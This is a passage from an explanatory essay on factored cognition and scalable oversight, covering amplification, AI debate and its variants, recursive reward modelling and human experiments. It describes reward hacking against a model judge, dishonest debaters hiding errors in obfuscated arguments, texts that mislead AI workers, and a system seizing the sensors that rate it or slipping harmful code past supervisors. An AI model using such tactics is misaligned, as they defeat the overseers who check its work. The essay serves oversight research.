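When no shortcut exists, or training fails to find it, the models perform worse than the trees they should imitate. Model 50 may then be no better than model 49, although its tree has twice as many people. The developer could still get better answers from a person working with several copies of model 49, and could add a few more levels of such people. But each extra level would multiply the work needed for an answer, and the developer would have no model that gives the same answers with much less work.

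### How errors build up

Take a tree in which every worker above the lowest level asks ten others, with four levels and therefore 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers. Suppose each worker independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, and a single mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. The chance that the answer is right is

0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014

or about 0.001%. On average, 11 of the workers will have made a mistake.

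Now let three workers answer each question separately, using the same replies from below, and pass on the majority's answer. A vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 1,111 votes go right is

(1 − 0.000298)¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.72

So tripling the labour raises the tree's chance of success from about 0.001% to about 72%. Five workers per question would raise it to about 99%.

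In the training loop, each model learns from the previous model's answers, including its mistakes. If the person needs two correct replies for each answer, the error rate roughly doubles every round, even if the person and the training add no mistakes. An initial error rate of one in a million would grow to about 65% after twenty rounds. Over 99 rounds, no realistic starting accuracy would be enough without error correction.

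The assumption that every answer matters is pessimistic. When Cotra's clones look for a house, a wrong figure for the walkability of one neighbourhood will rarely change which house they choose. Workers can also notice that two replies don't fit together and ask again. But voting works this well only because the mistakes are independent. If one question in a thousand misleads everyone in the same way, a tree of this size has about a 33% chance of containing no such question, and adding voters can't raise its success rate above that.

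### Reliability amplification

Christiano treats independent failures and shared ones as separate problems. For independent failures he proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a group that fails less often. In his version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes.

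Suppose each of the three copies has a 1% chance of being harmful. Two or more will be harmful about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one will be harmful about 2.9% of the time. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the harmful one in a third of the cases with one harmful copy, so the total risk would still be about 1%. All the benefit therefore comes from the good copies' ability to recognise each other's proposals more often than chance.

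Ordinary computers correct errors by repeating a calculation and taking the most common result. This works because there is only one correct result, but many questions have several good answers. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies of this agent that pick good answers can't agree on one, the group can't single out the bad answer, and the risk of choosing it stays at 1%.

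Longer tasks are harder still, because three copies may have three different plans. Once the group takes the first step of one plan, the other two copies need to understand it well enough to continue if the copy that proposed it fails. The harmful copy also must not be much smarter than the others, or it may persuade them to accept proposals with faults they can't see.

Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so this process lowers capability. Christiano writes the gain in capability from one round of amplification as Δ′ and the factor by which it multiplies the failure rate as R′. A round of reliability amplification costs an amount of capability Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two makes progress if

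Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose each round of amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a vote removes 4 units and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of amplification and one vote then add 6 − 4 = 2 units of capability and leave the failure rate unchanged. If the vote removed 7 units, the models would become less capable. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the condition could hold.

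### Security amplification

Voting can't help when the same text misleads every copy. Christiano calls such a text an attack, whether or not anyone designed it. He uses "security amplification" to mean building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

His main idea is that no worker should see the whole text. Suppose a worker behaves badly whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the system gives each word of a message containing that phrase to a different worker, and lets others ask those workers what the words mean, the group might understand the message without anyone reading the phrase. Workers could still come across the phrase by chance while thinking, but an attacker would find it harder to make that happen.

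To make this more precise, *Universality and security amplification* measures how complicated a question is by how unlikely someone would be to ask it. If a broad but harmless way of picking questions at random produces the question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k⁰ the complexity of the simplest questions, which the group can't split any further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can split every dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. A successful attack on the group must then be more complex than one on a single worker. Groups made of such groups would be safer still.

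Pieces can be simpler in this sense because many different questions lead to the same subquestion. "When did it happen?" may come up whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano's random selection includes subquestions of random questions. With 16 subquestions per question, he finds that a subquestion is simpler than the original if it leaves out about five bits of information, which means it could have come from about 32 equally likely questions. He was sure this wouldn't turn out to be the right definition, and hoped someone would improve it.

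Christiano also considered how many questions a careful person could face without meeting an attack. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year, and a more selective search could substitute for many more. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack against a well-prepared person. He felt unsafe with 10³⁰, which is also about the number of workers in the tree of 100 levels. Most of those workers would have to receive already familiar questions.

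That restriction keeps workers from using some of what they know. Someone who knows French can translate a sentence by reading it, but may not be able to explain how. If no worker may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the workers can only look up words in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. In effect, he replaces the person with someone who can answer only the billion most common questions, and asks whether a large enough group of such people could still become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck.

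So making the method safe also makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy. Trees of people who see only short, familiar questions must now match a long thinker, using dictionaries and other outside sources to recover the skills they have lost, whereas before it was enough for trees of ordinary people to do so. A defence of the hypothesis that relies on long messages or on the workers' expert intuitions doesn't support this version. Christiano later said that splitting up the input in this way can't provide security on its own, although he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

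### A tree that stops improving

Suppose the models improve for ten rounds and then stop, so that model 11 gives exactly the same answers as model 10. Replacing model 10 with model 11 then no longer changes what the person says. That is the definition of HCH, so more rounds of perfect distillation would change nothing. The answers may be excellent, or they may be mistakes that support each other.

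Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a Go network that chooses better moves the longer it runs, up to a point. Someone might train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then let it continue from there. If the first network would eventually settle on mediocre moves, the second will too, only sooner, because the process includes no information about who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually.

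A tree that stops improving can still be worth imitating if it stops at a useful level. Alex Zhu, explaining Christiano's plan, suggested that 1,000 competent people working together for ten years could make real progress on preventing nuclear war, and that an AI system might do similar work much faster and more cheaply. A model that matched such a team would be very valuable even if it never improved again. Armstrong thought that a person with a moderately capable model, perhaps after ten rounds, might be better than a person alone at working out how to align more powerful systems. That would require only a limited form of the hypothesis, although he didn't think the hypothesis's supporters usually presented the method this way. A commenter who had worked with Ought replied that this was one of Ought's main ideas for using the method.

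The answer also depends on what other developers can build. Christiano thought a safe method even ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly fail, because developers would use the rivals instead. If the tree stops at a level that other methods soon pass, imitating it won't prevent anyone from building more capable systems without this training.

A developer would also need to notice when the models stop improving. After that point, further rounds of imperfect training can still add errors and reward persuasive answers, with no more capability to gain. The developer can measure progress on tasks with known answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, but the models could stop improving much earlier on the tasks the method is meant for.

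## A weaker version for debate: a checkable decomposition exists

In iterated amplification, people have to find the subquestions. Debate gives this job to the AI systems. Two of them argue before a human judge, who only has to check a claim they have singled out. Harth argued that debate therefore rests on a different hypothesis, which comes to this:

> For every question, the correct answer has a tree of supporting claims whose end points the judge can all verify.

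The answer is at the top of the tree. The claims directly below a claim explain it, and one of them is that the others together imply it. The end points are the claims with nothing below them. This version only requires that a suitable tree exists, whereas HCH has to find the answer.

### The game, move by move

Call the two systems Alice and Bob. Harth's idealised game goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question and gives an explanation of her answer.
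2. Bob points to one claim in the explanation. He can choose the claim that the others imply the answer.
3. Alice either explains that claim, in which case Bob points again, or leaves it to the judge.
4. The judge tries to verify the last claim. If she is confident that it is true, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins, even if the judge thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true.

Suppose the correct answer has a tree of the required kind. An ideal Alice can search through every possible explanation, so she finds the tree and takes her moves from it. Whichever claim Bob picks, either the tree contains an explanation of it or the judge can verify it, so Alice wins.

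Now suppose Alice gives a wrong answer. Her explanation must contain a false claim, because if all its claims were true, including the claim that the others imply her answer, her answer would be true too. Bob points to the false claim. Any explanation of that claim must also contain a false one, so the game ends on a false claim. If the judge is never confident of something false, Bob wins. Alice therefore does best by giving the correct answer.

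The judge checks only one end point of the tree, even though a tree 20 explanations deep, with two claims in each explanation, has more than a million. That one is good evidence about the rest because Bob chose the path to it by looking for the weakest point.

### HCH with a decomposition oracle

Harth describes ideal debate as almost the same as HCH plus a decomposition oracle, an imagined helper that always supplies the best decomposition. With the oracle, a worker proving that there are infinitely many primes doesn't have to think of multiplying primes together, only check that the idea works. Literal HCH could imitate the oracle by brute force, but Harth rules out brute force.

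The oracle removes Harth's main objection to HCH, that a worker has too little time to improve her questions by working on earlier ones. The judge still can't learn a new skill during a debate. Harth thinks this matters less in debate than in HCH, because following an argument seems to take only a limited set of skills. Formal logic, for example, reduces every proof to a short list of permitted steps, but nobody has a similar list for discovering proofs.

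Irving and colleagues had already noted this advantage in 2018, writing that debate can work even if no human could generate good enough subquestions. Debate can also be much shallower. Cotra's clones needed a thirteen-round knockout to choose among 6,000 neighbourhoods, whereas in a debate Alice names a neighbourhood, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. But the advantage disappears if developers change amplification so that the system asking the subquestions learns to expose errors in the answers, because that system then does what Bob does in a debate.

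### A judge who cannot follow the proof

Harth shows how this works with the textbook exercise about nilpotent operators, which is to prove that applying T² + T + I over and over can't turn every list of seven numbers into zeros. Alice can split the proof into seven claims:

1. There are a number λ and a list v, not all zeros, such that T multiplies v by λ.
2. T² + T + I therefore multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1.
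3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. This number, which we can call α, is positive.
5. From claims 2 to 4, T² + T + I multiplies v by a positive number.
6. Applying T² + T + I k times therefore multiplies v by αᵏ, which never gives all zeros.
7. From claims 1 to 6, T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

If Bob points to claim 3, the judge needs only school algebra and doesn't have to know what an operator is. Expanding (λ + ½)² gives λ² + λ + ¼, and adding ¾ gives the left-hand side. For claim 1, she can look up the theorem about spaces of odd dimension without understanding why it is true. Harth thinks only claims 2 and 7 would require Alice to explain concepts from the subject.

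A better decomposition has only three top-level claims: v exists, T² + T + I multiplies v by some positive number α, and the result follows from these two facts. The judge then learns where α comes from only if Bob disputes the second claim. Much of Alice's skill lies in leaving out such details until somebody needs them.

Harth's wording also contains a slip that a judge who knows only school algebra would probably miss. His fifth and sixth claims state that a multiple of v is "greater than 0", but v is a list of numbers, some of which may be negative. The slip is harmless here, but the claims should say that the result isn't all zeros, which is what the proof needs.

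### Why short debates can settle enormous questions

In the original game, both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how much this can achieve. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if she gives the correct 11 for the numbers below 32, she must claim 8 for the rest, where there are 7. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and she has to split it again. After six splits she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 57 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 19. For numbers of up to 100 digits, 333 splits are enough, although nobody could check all the numbers one by one.

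Their theorem generalises this. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge who works in polynomial time and for whom optimal play, over a polynomial number of statements, gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard fact about PSPACE, that we can write each of its questions q in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where H is a quick test. In words, there is an x₀ such that, whatever x₁ is, there is an x₂, and so on, for which the test comes out true. We can read this as a game in which Alice picks x₀, Bob picks x₁, Alice picks x₂, and the judge applies H at the end. Alice can force a win exactly when the answer to q is yes. With no statements at all, the judge can settle only problems in P. With one statement from Alice, she can settle those in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

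PSPACE is also the class of problems that a tree of workers with polynomial depth can solve. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. 23 bits are enough if a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge reads his choice and checks that gate.

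Optimal play assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range Alice is lying about. It also assumes that the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake. Training has to produce nearly optimal strategies, but debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an opponent who starts lying again. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested separately in each setting.

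"AI Safety via Debate" includes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two systems argued by revealing pixels. In this setting, a few small facts can settle the question, and a player can't lie about a pixel once it is visible.

### Testing debate on physics questions

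Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and several colleagues tried the game with people. They explain in *Writeup* that they wanted a way for non-experts to get correct and helpful answers from experts. The questions were physics problems about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win and how the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made each round a fixed exchange of claims and objections, with one claim carried into the next round. Others used a word in one sense and later said they had meant another, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of her opponent saved when the statement was made.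 Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

Many of the judges recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted judges who could reason well but would still find the problems too hard.

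One problem survived all these changes. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps and at least one error that nobody involved can find. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They don't give a success rate, and Barnes's team hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. We therefore know that skilled debaters can produce such arguments and that their opponents got stuck, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

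### How to hide an error from yourself

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest Alice says that it is prime and defends this with two claims. The first is that it has no prime factor below some number X, and the second is that it has none from X up to, but not including, RSA-2048 itself. Bob knows that at least one claim is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could keep splitting the range that contains a factor until he found one. He can only guess, and if he guesses wrong, he attacks a true claim.

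Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. She then makes two claims:

- A
- if A, then F

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Alice can split each claim into two using further statements that nobody is sure about, and again exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Bob is certain that F is false, but each claim he looks at is almost certainly true.

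Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't reveal it under cross-examination, and Bob can't win by questioning her more cleverly.

A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as obfuscated ones. The partial honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano show already have around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often has to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. A dishonest Bob can also say that an honest argument contains a mistake he can't find, which is exactly what an honest Bob says of an obfuscated argument.

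Checking claims at random doesn't help much either. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 100 of them finds it only 10% of the time. Random checks work much better when a few mistakes don't change the conclusion. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong, checking 59 steps of an argument with a wrong conclusion has about a 95% chance of finding a wrong step.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example itself to defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that proving a number composite is much easier than searching for its factors. In the physics debates, an expert's suspicion was often harder to put into words. After solving hundreds of similar problems, she might feel that one approach is clean and another will get messy. She can be right to be 90% confident but unable to write an argument that makes a layperson equally confident.

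None of this refutes the hypothesis as Harth stated it, since the correct answer still has its tree. But the argument about wrong answers fails, because it requires Bob to find a false claim whenever there is one, and only an ideal player is certain to do that. For real players, Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small compared with the computation available to the debaters, or robust enough to survive several errors. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly those whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full.

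Harth was a little disheartened by this result. He gave about an 80% chance that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons, but that included the chance that it would fail for practical reasons first. For the idealised game alone, he said about 60%.

### Obfuscation in amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might also be an important limitation for iterated amplification, where the equivalent is a decomposition that contains questions the model can't answer. Suppose a worker wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks 1,000 helpers to look for factors in 1,000 different ranges. Each helper is a trained model that can't search its range, so it replies that there is very probably no factor there, which is true for nearly every range. The worker combines the replies and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

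Everyone in this example is honest, but the worker chose the wrong subquestions, and she can't tell the replies from those of a good decomposition without working through the whole tree. She is better off than Bob because no opponent chose the decomposition to confuse her, and she can ask for a primality test instead. HCH with an unlimited budget isn't affected, because its workers can search every range completely. The problem arises when a model has to stand in for a tree that is too big to run.

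### Doubly-efficient debate: write out the whole argument

One repair is to require that the honest side be able to write out its argument in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats a task as a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes down every step with its result, predicting the human judgements where they are needed. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player needs only about T log T steps of computation, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed to judge the debate does not depend on T.

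An obfuscated argument fails here because Alice can't defer any part of her argument. To claim that a number has no factor in some range, she has to write out the search, and Bob can check it line by line.

Human judgement is inconsistent, so the 2023 paper also has a version for judges whose answers vary. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step in answering is to exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters check the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw. When the computation needs random numbers, Alice and Bob both contribute to them, so neither can choose a convenient outcome. Irving and colleagues had left that problem open in 2018.

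This version needs a stability condition. If we change the probability of every human answer by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ, for some modest K. Without this limit, errors too small to measure at one step could add up over T steps and reverse the conclusion. When the condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that percentage.

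The number of judgements grows with K² but not with T. It can still be large. With the figures in the written protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof isn't optimized to keep this number low, and a computer-checked version of it uses different figures.

This is a severe change to the hypothesis. The correct answer must have a complete argument that people could check with enough patience and that is short enough for the AI system to write down. That argument must include the million end points that nobody had to visit in ideal debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a powerful system may do computations for which no such argument exists.

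### Prover-estimator debate: say how likely each claim is

The second repair keeps the tree but no longer asks Bob to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues make Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. A round works like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
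4. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of an error, in proportion to its size, and loses if she is wrong.

The debate tests Bob's earlier estimates against his later ones. In the final round, human judgement replaces the later estimates. The rewards increase each round so that the last round counts most.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player has any idea which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice must pick one, and it will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She knows that Bob's numbers can't all be exactly right, but she can't exploit this because she doesn't know where they are wrong.

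According to the theorem, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her decomposition is stable and she can answer every subclaim that might come up. A dishonest Alice can't win on average against a suitable Bob, whether or not her decomposition is stable. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more. The computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in a round, and one factor in it is about 500 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

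A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies do. Overturning this conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If we pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited, but the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

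When every subclaim in an argument is essential, ρ is as large as the number of subclaims. Honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of five, her guaranteed reward is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Bob must be precise enough for differences of that size to matter. The method therefore saves work only when arguments have some redundancy.

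The first version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

If every good argument for a true answer is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. The obvious example of such an argument is a mathematical proof in which every line matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this outcome deliberately, because the rules provide no way to distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one. They argue that in empirical or legal questions, we should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on many vague judgements all being exactly right.

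If an argument is robust enough, we may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show how a single system can prove its answer to a judge, provided that the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the judge has to make on the order of 100 judgements in the version that needs the fewest, however many the full computation would use. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, a judge facing one system has to check them all.

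### Training models to debate

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but a developer also needs training to find them. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator games and found that the models settled into poor strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others stopped conveying useful information. The equilibrium in the theorem may well exist, but ordinary training did not reach it.

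Results with simpler forms of debate are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When a single model was trained to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When a second model argued against it, scores and accuracy could rise together.

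*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports a test that takes less compute, in which a debater generates several answers and the one that does best in debate is kept. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with weaker models as judges, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten answers raised accuracy by 20–40%. When answers began to win because of the judge's mistakes, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. Improving both debaters did no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the one who proposed answers and keeping the critic fixed. So these gains came mostly from having a critic, and little came from the contest the theory relies on, in which each side forces the other to improve.

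The judge's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one model. Debate helped on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One of the pairings above that level had Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

All these tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. The results are evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool, but they are weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, which are most dangerous when no one can check the answer another way.

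### What debate drops and what it adds

Debate drops the demand that people with a few minutes each must discover how to split a problem. It also drops the demand that they combine the results, since the judge looks at one claim and not at a thousand replies. In exchange, it makes demands on the AI systems and on the arguments themselves:

| Version | What must exist | Who must find what |
|---|---|---|
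| HCH | A route to the answer that the workers can follow | The workers find the subquestions |
| Ideal debate | A tree whose end points the judge can verify | One debater finds the tree, and the other finds a false claim in any rival tree |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A complete argument that people could check, not too sensitive to small changes in their judgements | One debater writes it all out, and the other finds a wrong step |
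| Prover-estimator debate | A stable decomposition | The prover can answer every subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities that the prover can't reliably fault |

With ideal players, the debate version is the weaker hypothesis. A sound run of HCH produces a checkable tree, but such a tree can exist even if HCH never finds it.

With real players, neither version implies the other. An unlimited tree of workers can discover that RSA-2048 isn't prime by trying every possible factor. The record of their work would be a sound argument, but it would have far too many steps for any debater to write out or check for errors. If that were the only argument, HCH would succeed and debate would fail. Even someone who believes that thinking can be split up among people needs a separate reason to believe that two trained systems can find the flaw in a bad decomposition.

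## Weaker versions limited to some tasks or to evaluation, and their tests

Ideal debate still requires every correct answer to have a tree of claims that a judge can check. Some researchers defend weaker hypotheses. One is that people need to split up only the evaluation of answers, not the work of finding them. Another is that splitting needs to work only for some valuable tasks. A third is that splitting up a model's reasoning makes it easier for supervisors to inspect, which may be worth some loss of capability.

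### Splitting up only the evaluation

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and several colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on the claim about evaluation. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. When the outputs become too hard to rate, developers using the recursive version give the raters assistants already trained by the same method on easier rating tasks. To rate a transit plan, no matter how the first model came up with it, a person might have one assistant look for errors in the cost estimates and another compare the passenger forecasts with those for similar cities.

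In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller described a similar scheme, which he called factored evaluation. In his example, two people read a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One tries to answer questions about the article honestly, and the other tries to trick a judge who hasn't read it. When asked whether the project could have worked, one says that the approach had fundamental problems and the other says that it failed only because military commanders opposed it. The judge can't choose between these answers, so she asks subquestions. One argument for the project is that a television programme built a boat from the same material. She asks whether anything refutes this, and eventually has to choose between two quotations from the article. According to one of them, the presenters doubted the material would work for a ship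 of that size, which settles the point.

In the general template, the task is now a question and two proposed answers, and the tree has to pick the answer that a fully informed judge would pick. This is a special case of the original claim, because "Which of these answers is better?" is itself a question. The claim about judging answers can hold where the claim about finding them fails. Ramanujan may have needed years of practice to solve the puzzle about the numbered houses, but anyone with a calculator can check the solution by confirming that the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706.

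With an unlimited budget, the two claims become nearly equivalent again. A tree that could compare any two answers could run a knockout tournament among all possible pages of text and return the winner. With 100 symbols and 3,000 characters to a page, there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates and about 20,000 rounds. A good page that won each comparison with 99.99% probability would win the tournament only about 14% of the time, and its opponents would include the most persuasive wrong answers that fit on a page. Real training searches far fewer answers, but it also favours those the evaluators wrongly prefer, so evaluation that works only on typical answers isn't enough.

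### A case for safety without HCH

In a 2023 online discussion with Christiano and Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, Wei Dai asked whether researchers had lost interest in debate and iterated amplification because of obfuscated arguments. Leike replied that there had never been good reason to believe that either method, or recursive reward modelling, would scale indefinitely. But he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the alignment research tasks that interested him most. He guessed that such methods would provide much of what was needed to align automated researchers of roughly human ability, and that other techniques would have to provide the rest.

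Christiano also thought it unlikely that debate or iterated amplification would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments. Like Leike, he saw little sign yet that these arguments were a practical problem for systems modestly above human ability.

He also pointed out that Leike's argument for safety differs from the one for iterated amplification. Both methods split up tasks and train increasingly capable models, but Leike's argument depends on the balance between offence and defence when teams of weaker agents check the work of stronger ones, not on HCH being good. Leike described the question as whether a smart system could slip something malicious, such as harmful code, past a motivated human supervisor helped by a similarly smart system.

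This is a much lower standard than matching someone who thinks for a long time. The supervisor and her assistants only have to find the flaws that one particular system can hide. But the standard rises with the system's ability, so success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next. Wei Dai objected that, in practice, the burden of proof falls on sceptics, who have to produce convincing arguments to stop a company's plan. He wrote that the company should instead need much stronger theoretical foundations before it tries to build a human-level alignment researcher.

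Leike and Christiano may also have disagreed about whether evaluators should judge a proposed action before it is carried out or judge its results afterwards. Christiano preferred to rely more on judging actions beforehand. But an AI system may know things about an action's consequences that its overseers don't, and then their judgement holds it back. If they judge results instead, a system could earn the highest rating by taking control of the sensors or computers that produce the ratings. Christiano didn't think either problem was large in 2023, but he expected both to grow. Leike had raised a similar difficulty about code. If a program might contain something that breaks out of its test environment, reviewers can't run it to find out whether it works, and nobody knew how much harder this makes their job.

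### Some tasks instead of all

A method that works only for reviewing code or searching the medical literature would still give people a way to supervise AI on that work. If it worked for alignment research, it might help them find a better method for everything else. But a claim limited to some tasks is useful only if it identifies a feature that predicts in advance which tasks will succeed, such as having parts that don't depend on each other. Otherwise, anyone can make it true by counting only the tasks on which splitting has worked, just as one can make the original claim true by writing the answers into the instructions.

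Which tasks a weaker version leaves out also matters. Wentworth's warning that a single problem nobody can split into parts might ruin a plan applies here. A developer who can supervise a model's arithmetic but not its honesty has not solved the problem that iterated amplification was meant to solve.

### Splitting up thought to make it visible

In its 2022 tutorial, Ought places machine learning systems on a scale, from those whose developers reward only the final result to those that work through steps people understand and are supervised at each step. Ought regards factored cognition as a prerequisite for making language models' reasoning explicit enough to supervise in this way.

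For example, a model asked whether a drug works could answer in a single call. Or it could list the trials, use a separate call to extract each trial's result, and combine the results in a final call. A doctor who doubts the conclusion can open the call for one trial and compare its reply with the published report. She might reasonably prefer the second method even if it were right slightly less often, because she could find some of its mistakes.

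The benefit depends on the steps actually producing the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 2023 that splitting questions can make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model reached its answer. But messages could still carry hidden meanings, and steps that look harmless individually could add up to something harmful.

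### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay programming experiment with input from Ought. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen them before. The programmers chose how to split up the work themselves. Success meant getting the correct answer, which the website can verify.

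The relay players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while a single player would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes. So the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, as the organisers concluded, but many problems got too little time for a fair test. Only 25 had chains of more than five people. The organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and the players might have improved with practice.

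The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code left in the final program. The program was too big for anyone to find the line in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and reading for the whole ten minutes. The same player made good progress when the notes contained a specific request, such as a fast test of whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the whole problem.

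These cases support the argument that understanding gets lost in text, but they also suggest a way to reduce the loss, because a clearly stated subquestion worked much better than a full history. The relay was a poor setting for such subquestions because every player received the whole document. In 2019 Ought moved to software that showed each person only one part of a tree.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

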